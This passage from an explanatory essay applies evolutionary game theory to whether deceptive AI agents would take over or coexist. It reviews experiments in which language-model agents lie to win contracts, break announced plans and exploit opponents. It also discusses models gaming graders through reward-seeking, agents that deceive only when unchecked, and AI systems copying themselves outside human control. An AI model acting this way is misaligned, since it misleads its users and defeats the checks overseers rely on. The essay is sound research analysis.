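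All four members first chose a contribution at the same time. They then took turns seeing the group's current total and changing their own contribution, until the game ended at a random point. Only the final contributions counted. The students played at least seven games, with new groups each time.

The researchers plotted each student's contributions against the average contribution of the rest of the group and fitted a straight line. They called the student a free rider if the line stayed below 25 tokens, a cooperator if it never fell below 25, and a reciprocator, their term for a conditional cooperator, if it rose from below 25 to above it. Three students, or 4%, matched none of these types.

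| Type | Students | Average final contribution | Average earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 17 (20%) | 7 tokens | 76 cents |
| Reciprocators | 53 (63%) | 24 tokens | 72 cents |
| Cooperators | 11 (13%) | 37 tokens | 70 cents |

Kurzban and Houser found no statistically significant difference in earnings between the types and concluded that the population was in a stable equilibrium. Theory predicts that the types earn equal payoffs at such an equilibrium. But free riders earned the most on average, and with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Even if every game counted as an independent observation, the data would be consistent with free riders truly earning anywhere from about zero to 12 cents more than cooperators.

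Free riders earned about 9% more than cooperators, a small lead that would matter in evolution. If the number of offspring were proportional to earnings and children inherited their parents' type, the ratio of free riders to cooperators would double in eight or nine generations.

Free riders contributed 29 fewer tokens than cooperators, which saved them about 15 cents, but they earned only 6 cents more. These earnings imply that cooperators' three groupmates gave about 78 tokens in total, while free riders' groupmates gave about 60, probably because reciprocators gave more when a cooperator had raised the group's total.

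This kind of reciprocity can make earnings similar without making the mixture stable. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two reciprocators earn 20 each, and two free riders earn nothing. When a free rider meets a reciprocator, the free rider gains 4 and the reciprocator loses 2 in the first round, and neither earns anything afterwards. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which reciprocators take over if they start above one ninth of the population and free riders take over if reciprocators start below it.

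Adding unconditional cooperators complicates this result because they do as well as reciprocators when there are no free riders. They can therefore become more common by chance, which gives free riders someone to exploit. Mice can spread among Retaliators in the same way. Houser and Kurzban mention models in which free riders and reciprocators settle at a lasting mixture, but their experiment didn't test those models' assumptions.

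The players' reactions don't fit a snowdrift game either. Few were mismatchers, Eichenseer and Moser's term in *Conditional cooperation* (2020) for people who do the opposite of what others do. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, only the three unclassified students switched from high contributions to low ones as others gave more. Most people raised or lowered their contributions with their group's, which tends to push groups towards high or low contributions.

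Houser and Kurzban compared total contributions across groups with different mixes of free riders, reciprocators and cooperators. Replacing a free rider with a reciprocator, or a reciprocator with a cooperator, was associated with about 20 more tokens in the final pool, out of a possible 200. This shows that a group's members affect how much it produces, but Houser and Kurzban didn't test whether free riders lost their lead over the other types as they became more common.

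In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. The paper also treats similar earnings as support for coexistence, but in its first experiment, cheating paid better because people took longer to stop cooperating. Whether earnings look equal can therefore depend on how long the game has lasted.

Even exactly equal earnings would be weak evidence about evolution. The students earned about $20 for 90 minutes, and nobody knows whether people who free ride in such games have more children or whether others copy them. The Economist's *Games people play* (2005) reported the findings enthusiastically but also warned that success in a laboratory game is very different from reproductive success.

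### Do people keep their type?

A stable mixture of types also requires people to stay the same type. Houser and Kurzban checked this with the games that some students played after the first seven. Reciprocators behaved almost exactly as before. Free riders still gave less than their groupmates, but they now gave over 0.8 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average, up from about 0.2 in the first seven games. Cooperators also began to behave more like reciprocators.

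People retested in the same game tended to repeat their earlier behaviour, but behaviour changes more when the payoffs change. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022, published in a journal in 2026), Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Few of the second players were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and most changed strategy between games. Second players were more likely to return cooperation when cheating would gain them less or harm their partner more.

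Types are also less distinct outside the laboratory. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* (2025) followed members of food clubs who helped each other with orders. Most had a usual role, but many switched roles from one order to the next. Members who usually gained more than they gave still helped sometimes, and those who usually gave more received help with most orders. This looks more like individuals mixing their behaviour than a population of fixed types.

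### What punishment changes

In the standard public goods game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone else in the group. Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce a particular groupmate's earnings. Many cooperators punished free riders even when they couldn't expect to benefit later. Contributions stayed much higher in groups that could punish than in groups that couldn't.

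In the game with 20 tokens each, suppose a contributor can pay 2 tokens to take 6 from a free rider. If three contributors all punish the fourth player for free riding, that player's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 26, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

Punishment is much less effective when free riders are common. A lone contributor who punishes three free riders ends up with 2 tokens, while each free rider has 22. If earnings determined reproduction, punishers could keep out a few free riders but couldn't invade a population of them. Bacteria that poison cheaters have the same weakness.

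Punishment is also a public good. In the example, each punisher earns 22 tokens, but a contributor who left the punishing to the other two would earn 24. Still, people who free ride on contributions don't necessarily free ride on punishment. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) classified people as free riders or conditional cooperators, then had them play a public-goods game once, and found that the free riders did their part of the punishing.

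Across 187 measured effects of rewards and punishments in social dilemmas, punishments raised cooperation by an average of 0.7 standard deviations and rewards by 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. But in repeated two-player games, paying to punish a partner usually failed to restore cooperation, and some partners punished back.

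## Simulations and experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers can copy a successful AI agent exactly, unlike a human player in a public-goods game, so they could watch a strategy spread through a population. Only some experiments with competing agents have tried this. The experiments show that agents built on language models often lie when lying might help them win. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether liars would take over, die out or settle at a steady share.

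### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie.

The client, played by the model GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. Another copy of GPT-4o had access to each bidder's true costs and abilities and counted the false claims. Two human experts reviewed 50 of the contests and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time.

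The bidders were six leading models from 2025. After a five-round session, one bidder in each pair reviewed its performance and rewrote its own strategy. The results below come from the version in which nobody told the bidders whether they could lie.

| Model | Contests won before | Contests won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
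| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After the revision, all six models won more often and deceived in more of their turns. The false claims were mostly deliberate. In a smaller set of contests, agents that had revised their strategies without guidance identified all their own deceptive statements when asked to assess them.

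In Ying and colleagues' study, revising their strategies made agents lie more often, but it didn't turn honest agents into liars. Deception was already common before any agent revised its strategy, with at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Ying and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would support Hendrycks's argument that competition favours agents that deceive.

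It is also unclear how much the extra lying helped. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most, by 20 percentage points, but its win rate rose the least. The win rates before revision are strangely low. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the bidder that later revised its strategy won at most 10% of contests, and its opponent won at most 4%. If the client always picks a winner, two equally good bidders should each win half the time. GPT-5's rise to 48% brought it close to that even split, and may partly reflect the client naming a winner more often.

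### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

For deception to be an evolutionarily stable strategy in this contest, a rare honest bidder would have to do worse against deceivers than deceivers do against each other. Ying and colleagues did not test this by introducing honest agents into a population of deceivers. Each agent revised its strategy once, and strategies did not become more or less common depending on how well they did. The clients also kept no record of who had lied to them.

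The closest experiment to such a test used ten scenarios and three of the models. Before revising their strategies, some agents received advice to win without lying, and others received advice to deceive. Gemini won every contest after the honest advice, and Kimi won 90% after the deceptive advice. Their opponents were allowed to lie, and bidders allowed to lie usually did, so Gemini's result is evidence against the claim that deceivers would keep honest agents out.

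The evidence for honesty is mixed, though. Agents given the honest advice still deceived in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session with it than agents without any advice. The advised agents had also revised their strategies, while their opponents hadn't.

Ying and colleagues have better evidence that deceptive strategies work in unfamiliar settings. When agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every contest with the deceptive strategy, while Qwen won 67% with the honest one. Success in new settings could help deceivers spread among agents that do many kinds of work, but these results don't show what would happen once deceivers were common.

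Even with changing shares, a contest like this would be unlikely to produce a stable mixture. Suppose the client always picks one of two bidders, and a deceiver beats an honest bidder with probability q. Two bidders of the same type each win half the time. If bidders meet at random, then

deceivers' lead = q − 1/2,

whatever share of the population they make up. With q = 0.7, deceivers win 20 percentage points more often than honest bidders whether they are 1% or 99% of all bidders, so they take over.

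A stable mixture would require q to fall as deceivers spread, perhaps because clients who had lost money began to check claims. If q were 0.8 when deceivers were very rare and fell by 0.05 for every 10 percentage points they gained, they would settle at 60%. The client in the experiment didn't learn from one contest to the next, so past losses couldn't make it more careful.

### Agents that exchange their code

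In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) calculated how shares would change. Their agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, wrote programs to play games for them. Each program could read its opponent's code before choosing a move, and the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the results.

There were three types of agent. Payoff-maximising agents were told only to score as highly as possible. Cooperative agents were given the same goal but told not to deceive or exploit anyone, while deceptive agents were told to mislead opponents when this helped. Every pair of types played ten series of ten matches, with ten rounds per match.

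The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which is played on a grid where coins of two colours appear. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes one of those coins, so each player does well only if the other leaves its coins alone.

Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which types would spread.

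| Game | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Payoff-maximising agents take over |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | All-cooperative and all-deceptive populations are both stable |

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither deceivers nor cooperators could invade a population of the other type when they were rare. The outcome therefore depends on how common each type is at the start, as in a stag hunt. Cooperative agents probably survived in this game because it is easy to write programs that return cooperation and punish cheating. Such programs are harder to write for the Coin Game, where agents must also plan a route around the grid.

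Exploitation can continue in the Coin Game after the deceptive type disappears. Payoff-maximising agents rarely used feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead an opponent, but they did look for weaknesses and exploit them.

This study had the best chance of finding a stable mixture, because the replicator equation would have shown one if the payoffs had supported it. But the payoffs came from one model, with only ten series per pairing. Opponents could also read each other's code, whereas the client in the bidding contests couldn't check anything. Deceivers might do better where they can hide their plans.

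### Twelve agents and one survivor

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the Moran process, a standard model of evolution in small populations. At each step, the simulation copies one agent and replaces a randomly chosen agent with the copy. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. The simulation stops when only one type is left. If payoffs made no difference, a type that started with four of the 12 agents would take over in a third of runs.

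Four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. They did this under three kinds of prompt, giving 12 combinations of model and prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In some, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls noise.

Each simulated population had 12 agents, and each condition ran 500 times. In populations that started with four agents of each type and no noise, cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in ten of the 12 combinations, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. The table gives the range across the 12 combinations.

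| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Runs in which they took over | Expected if payoffs made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 52–77% | 67% |

Noise helped aggressive agents in every combination that started with equal numbers. Cooperative strategies that punish cheating can retaliate when noise flips a cooperative move, which ends cooperation between two agents that were both using cooperative strategies.

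No run could end in a mixture, because each one continued until a single type remained. In a population of 12, chance would eventually eliminate one type even if natural selection held the two in balance. But the payoffs can still be used to test whether each type could invade the other when rare. Without noise, in all 12 combinations, an aggressive agent earned less against a cooperative agent than cooperative agents earned against each other. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simplest prompt, for example, these payoffs were 1.89 and 2.98 points a round. A few aggressive agents therefore couldn't invade a cooperative population, so the two types couldn't coexist stably through mutual invasion.

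Long matches probably explain much of this, since an aggressive agent gains little from one successful attack if it then faces hundreds of rounds of retaliation. Aggressive strategies are also not necessarily deceptive. It is risky to generalise from these small populations, too. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents that learned from one another and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

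### Tournaments with older strategies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments in which language models played a prisoner's dilemma against ten well-known strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each type, and lasted five phases. After each phase, a type could gain agents if it scored above average or lose them if it scored below.

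When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, agents had little time to punish cheating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and disappeared by the third phase. The tournament ended with 16 Gemini agents and eight agents playing Suspicious Tit for Tat, a strategy that cheats first and then copies its partner's last move.

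The two survivors, Suspicious Tit for Tat and Gemini, do nearly the same thing when they meet. Suspicious Tit for Tat opens by cheating, Gemini almost always cheats, and both then keep cheating. They earn almost the same whatever their shares of the population, so selection would hardly correct a chance change in the mixture. This outcome is better described as a takeover by two kinds of cheaters than as coexistence.

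In another tournament, with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population didn't change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this a stable equilibrium, but it may be an effect of rounding. They multiplied each type's number of agents by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. A type with two agents and a score 10% above average would get

2 × 1.1² = 2.42,

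which rounds back to two. Without rounding, a type that kept this lead would more than double over the four updates. Any score between about 13% below average and 12% above it would have left the type with two agents. Each tournament also ran only once, so it is hard to tell selection from luck.

### Lying in a contest over resources

Agents often lied even without permission in an experiment by Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 2026). Twenty agents based on GPT-5 mini built up industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. The agents could announce whom they planned to attack next, or that they planned no attack.

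The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. When agents had no permission to lie, 44% of their announcements were false, compared with 65% when they had permission. Most false announcements were threats that the agent either didn't carry out or carried out against a different target. At most about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

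The 44% figure probably overestimates deliberate deception, because it includes every mismatch between an agent's words and its actions. An agent might announce an attack, for example, and then call it off because its target has rearmed.

In some runs, agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been. They broke promises of peace less often in these runs, but the overall rate of false announcements was almost unchanged. A record of past lies may therefore have little effect unless others use it to avoid or punish liars. Frequent lying didn't ruin the group, however. Populations with permission to lie kept somewhat more of the shared resource than those without permission, although this comparison rests on a small number of runs.

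All the agents used the same model, and agents that did well didn't gain copies. The 44% is a share of announcements, not of agents, and the experiment can't show whether a separate type of frequent liar would spread.

### When the size of the population decides the winner

Agents can also undermine a public good without deceiving anyone. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the agents kept their remaining units. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed those units with a probability the researchers varied from zero to one.

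An equal share of the target is 20 units per agent. When all six agents used the same model, four of the five models tested contributed about this much at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing only lost them money, so they seem to cooperate more by default than in response to the risk.

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing. Suppose it plays with five agents that each contribute exactly 20 units over the game, and the risk of catastrophe is 90% if the group misses the target. The pool ends at 118 units, two short of the target. The other five agents each have 20 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, so they keep 2 units each on average. Qwen has 22 left and keeps 2.2 on average. It does slightly better than its groupmates, but all six would have kept 20 units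 if Qwen had contributed 2 more. In the experiment, groups of five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in every mix of two models, then simulated agents that copied more successful ones.

| Risk of catastrophe | Favoured in a population of 6 | Favoured in a population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
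| 10% | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B |
| 50% or 90% | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, so an agent that earns slightly more than its groupmates spreads even if it makes them all poorer. In a population of 30, agents also compete with members of other groups, and those in successful groups earn far more. The change appeared in populations of only seven or eight agents. Griffin, West and Buckling found a similar effect in bacteria, where siderophore producers became more common only when tubes with more cells supplied more of the next generation.

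When the risk was 90%, selection in the smaller population lowered the expected share of games that reached the target to 47%, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. Whether competition rewards free riders can therefore depend on whom each agent has to outperform.

The simulation assumed that new types arrive so rarely that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. It therefore ranked models by how often each would make up the whole population. These rankings can't show a lasting mixture, but the measured payoffs could be used to test whether two models can each invade a population of the other.

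### Selection during training

Selection can also act on the behaviour of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A trait can become more common this way even if the grader never rewards it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, named after George Price, who wrote the 1973 paper on animal fights with Maynard Smith. If training gives each attempt a weight w, and z is one when the attempt shows the trait and zero when it doesn't, then

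change in the trait's share = covariance of w and z / average w.

The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed, and it exaggerates its confidence in 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures. If training gives successes twice the weight of failures, the share of attempts with exaggerated confidence rises from 20% to about 23%, even though the grades don't depend on how confident the model sounds.

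In one test of the equation, a very simple model chose from a fixed list of actions and was rewarded only for the quality of its choice. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative, closely matching the equation's predictions. A trait that none of the available actions showed couldn't spread.

With a fixed grader, a trait needn't become less useful as it spreads, so there may be no pressure returning it to a particular share of the population. Its share may still level off if every attempt earns the same score, because training then favours none of them and the mix of traits stops changing. Such a plateau would resemble the unchanged tournament population more than a balance between cheaters and cooperators.

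Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits a model has before reinforcement learning can gain an early lead. Bacterial cooperators had a similar advantage over rare cheaters when useful mutations arose mainly in the cooperative majority.

Researchers are particularly concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a simple mathematical model, that more varied training makes this more likely. A habit that works in one kind of task is reinforced only by that kind of task, while trying to please the grader can be reinforced by all of them. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, if training was varied enough.

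Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to please its grader often behaves exactly like one that acts to help its user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but the difference could be detected only once the coin was moved.

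*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates a model's motive to satisfy its grader from its motive to satisfy its users or developers. The models were trained on invented documents, which taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Both beliefs are necessary because a model that learns only that the grader prefers a certain style of code may adopt that style on the assumption that the user would like it too.

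Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This is direct evidence that training can strengthen reward-seeking, though it comes from one run and doesn't show where the trend would stop. Siding with a grader becomes deceptive when the grader rewards false claims that it can't check, as the client did in the bidding contests.

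### What could reveal a stable mixture

These experiments don't show how common deceptive agents are among those people use. A count from an open marketplace for agents would help, but like a single count of bacteria in soil, it wouldn't show why cheaters persist. A steady 5% of malicious agents could mean that deception stops being advantageous above that level. It could also mean that developers upload malicious agents as fast as moderators remove them, much as mutation replaces cheaters that selection eliminates. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need repeated counts, including some after moderation had become stricter or looser, and a way to find deceptive agents that nobody had reported.

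An experiment could test stability more directly by starting several populations with different shares of deceptive agents and copying the agents that succeed. Clients would also need to be able to learn from being deceived. Existing studies differ in how closely they follow this design.

| Study | What changes | Could it detect a stable mixture? |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder revises its strategy once | No, because shares don't change |
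| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Shares of three types, calculated from average payoffs | Yes, but they reported none |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Shares of three types among 12 agents | Not from the final outcomes, because runs end with one type |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Numbers of up to 12 types over five phases | Only weakly, because of rounding and single runs |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Resources, attacks and announcements | No, because successful agents gain no copies |
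| Huynh and colleagues | Which model holds the whole population | Not from the rankings, though the payoffs could help |
| *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* | How often one model shows a trait | Not between competing agents |
| Højmark and colleagues | One model's tendency to side with its grader | No, because the versions don't compete |

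## Whether the biological results carry over to AI agents

Researchers who expect deceptive AI agents to take over argue that competition will favour such agents, as it can favour cheaters among microbes. Critics reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed. But to predict whether deceptive agents would take over or persist as a minority, we also need to know whether deception would still benefit them once it was common.

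### The case for a takeover

Natural selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will act on AI agents because they meet three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- variation: agents differ, because companies, armies and individual users adapt them to different jobs;
- retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate them;
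- differential fitness: some kinds of agent spread faster than others, because more people adopt them.

Hendrycks expects the agents that spread to be selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own kind at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. Deception could help them spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An agent can also win customers by merely appearing useful. People are also less likely to switch off agents that hide dangerous behaviour, so deception becomes more common among the agents that remain. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build unselfish agents, other developers' agents will outcompete them.

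We can count honest agents as cooperators and deceptive ones as cheaters in the payoff table for two-player games. Hendrycks's reasons then suggest that T is greater than R, so a lone deceiver does better than the honest agents around it. For deceivers to take over, P must also be greater than S, so that a lone honest agent does worse than the deceivers around it. This is an inference from the theory. Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether P is greater than S, since yeast cheaters and cooperators meet all three and still coexist. Hendrycks also notes that stable equilibria in nature often include organisms that deceive others.

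Researchers could test whether P exceeds S by putting a few honest agents among deceivers and checking whether users copy the honest agents more often than they copy the deceivers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied, even the first condition, that T exceeds R, did not hold.

### The case for coexistence

Deception works only on those who trust the deceiver. If clients grow more suspicious as deceivers spread, each deceiver should gain less, and S could exceed P. Maynard Smith and Price made a similar argument about animals that bluff.

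An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose that a deceptive agent earns 4 more than an honest one when a client doesn't check its claims and 6 less when the client does. If clients check a share a of claims, then

deceivers' lead = 4 − 10a,

which is zero when clients check 40% of claims. The outcome depends on how checking changes as deceivers spread. The table assumes that it rises in a straight line.

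| Claims checked when deceivers are very rare | Claims checked when nearly all agents deceive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Deceivers settle at 33% |
| 10% | 60% | Deceivers settle at 60% |
| 10% | 30% | Deceivers take over |
| 50% | 100% | Deceivers die out |

T exceeds R in the first three rows, and S exceeds P in every row except the third. A stable mixture requires both, so it occurs only in the first two rows. As the second row shows, most agents in a stable mixture can be deceptive if clients are slow to become suspicious.

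Clients' suspicion must also reduce deceivers' earnings more than honest agents' earnings. If clients can't tell the two apart and pay every agent less, deceivers still earn more than honest agents, as cheaters do in the prisoner's dilemma. Deception limits its own spread only if clients can discover that an agent has deceived them and then check its later claims or avoid it. Researchers could test this by running markets with different shares of deceptive agents and measuring how much more a false claim earns than a true one in each.

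Checking also takes effort, and someone has to make it. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents that tended to copy more successful ones. Deceivers did better than truth-tellers when the two met, and investigators, which were honest and checked others' claims, did better than deceivers. Truth-tellers did better than investigators because they saved the cost of checking. With the payoffs in the main simulations, if agents meet at random and a share i of them are investigators, then

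deceivers' lead over truth-tellers = 0.1 − 0.5i.

The share of deceivers doesn't appear in this formula, so deceivers gain on truth-tellers whenever investigators make up less than 20% of the population, however common deception is. Investigators then become more common because they do well against deceivers, and they decline once most agents are honest. The three types kept rising and falling instead of settling. With these payoffs, the replicator equation gives a long-run average of 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators.

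The simulation supports part of the case for coexistence, because no type took over permanently as long as rare mutations kept bringing lost types back. But when Song and colleagues removed mutation in runs on a grid, the cycles usually ended with one type making up the whole population.

### Breeding and what buyers can see

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must produce selfish agents. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far people have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they will try to weed out deceitful ones. In payoff terms, which Boudry and Friederich don't use, such selection could push T below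 R, and deceivers could then never spread.

They acknowledge that bred systems can be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. But they point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much less dangerous. The comparison is weaker for deception, because a lie is easier to hide than a plane crash.

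Hendrycks anticipated the breeding argument and replied that competition limits what developers can choose. A company that picks whichever agent helps it keep up with its rivals is, in effect, carrying out natural selection. Buyers, too, can select only for what they see. People who reward answers they believe are true sometimes reward false ones that match their own mistaken beliefs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In an earlier paper, they argued that even if developers select for docility, online platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry responds to that earlier argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, saying that people who choose such agents are still breeders, though perhaps bad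 ones. He also argues that many breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, and that AI companies retrain their models to remove deception when they find it.

Retraining would reduce deception but could also change which kind remains. Suppose 10% of candidate models are deceptive, half of them crudely and half subtly, and a test catches 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If developers discard every model the test catches, deceptive models fall to 4.5% of those remaining, but 94% of these deceptive models are subtle. Repeating the same test would do little more, so developers would need better tests.

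Boudry also argues in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in deployed models isn't under selection, because how well a model deceives doesn't affect its future spread. That may be true of a chatbot whose developer designs the next version from scratch. The argument is less convincing for agents that customers hire, because customers who renew the agents with the most impressive reports may be selecting for exaggeration.

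Which agents people keep matters more than whether we call this breeding or natural selection. Researchers could audit agents' work some months later and compare agents that had actually performed equally well. Customers would be selecting for deception without meaning to if they had more often renewed the agents that overstated their results.

Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems reproduced without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape eventually, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. This contest would be a kind of coexistence. He points out that parasites rarely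 wipe out their hosts, but this evidence is biased because hosts that parasites drove extinct are missing from the species we can observe alive today.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable way to tell controlled breeding from open evolution. One possible measure is the share of new copies that no person approved.

### Many agents, few models

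A million AI agents may run on only a few models, and so may vary less than a million bacteria, which can include many independent mutants. Hendrycks expects agents to vary, partly because identical agents would share the same weaknesses. But he concedes that selection would be weaker with few different agents, so widespread use of the same models counts somewhat against the takeover argument.

The effects of copying on a stable mixture are inferred here. If agents were split equally among ten models, each either honest or deceptive, the deceptive share would have to be a multiple of 10%, so it could not be 5%. If one update made a model used by 40% of agents deceptive, the deceptive share could rise by 40 percentage points in a day. A mixture with a single balance point could still recover. But if the population could also settle into a state where everyone deceives, as in public-goods games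 that need several contributors, such a jump could push it into that state.

Copying also raises relatedness, which can protect honest agents. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, honest agents earn 3 from each other. A rare deceiver earns 4 from an honest agent and nothing from another deceiver. If a fraction r of its dealings are with its own copies, it earns

4(1 − r)

on average, so it can't spread if r is more than a quarter.

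This protection disappears if copies deceive outsiders but deal honestly with each other. Hendrycks similarly warns that AI systems may favour one another over people because they have more in common. Relatedness among agents therefore matters less when their main victims are human clients. To judge the effect of relatedness, researchers would need to know how many agents run on each model, how often copies deal with each other, and whether copies given different instructions are equally honest.

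### Deceptive acts and deceptive agents

An agent may be honest when someone could catch it and deceptive otherwise. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that punishment has not bred aggression out of people, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment.

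Such agents could take over while deception stayed rare. Suppose everyone else is honest, and an agent deceives only in the fraction u of its dealings where nobody can check. It earns

R + u(T − R)

on average, which is more than an honest agent earns as long as T exceeds R in those dealings. If u is 2%, every agent might eventually become a conditional deceiver, yet at most 2% of dealings would involve deception. A count of deceptive acts would suggest a small minority of deceivers, while a count of agents willing to deceive would show a complete takeover.

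Agents that can predict checks also undermine the case for coexistence. In the earlier example, deceivers declined when clients checked more than 40% of claims, because each failed deception lost them 6. An agent that knew which claims clients would check could avoid those losses. Its lead over an honest agent would be 4(1 − a). More checking would make it deceive less often, but it would keep a lead unless clients checked every claim.

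Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to get around selection, but they object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. The objection is fair if the claim is that selection creates deception from nothing. But selection can also spread a tendency that came from elsewhere, such as training or a customer's instructions.

Counting conditional deceivers, which make more false claims when they think nobody can check, requires a different test from counting liars. Researchers could give the same agent pairs of tasks that differ only in whether anyone appears able to check its claims, secretly check both, and compare the number of false claims. Removing the agents caught deceiving wouldn't remove the rule they follow from the population, just as removing males caught sneaking matings wouldn't remove the rule of sneaking only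 when small.

### Tactics that spread without their agents

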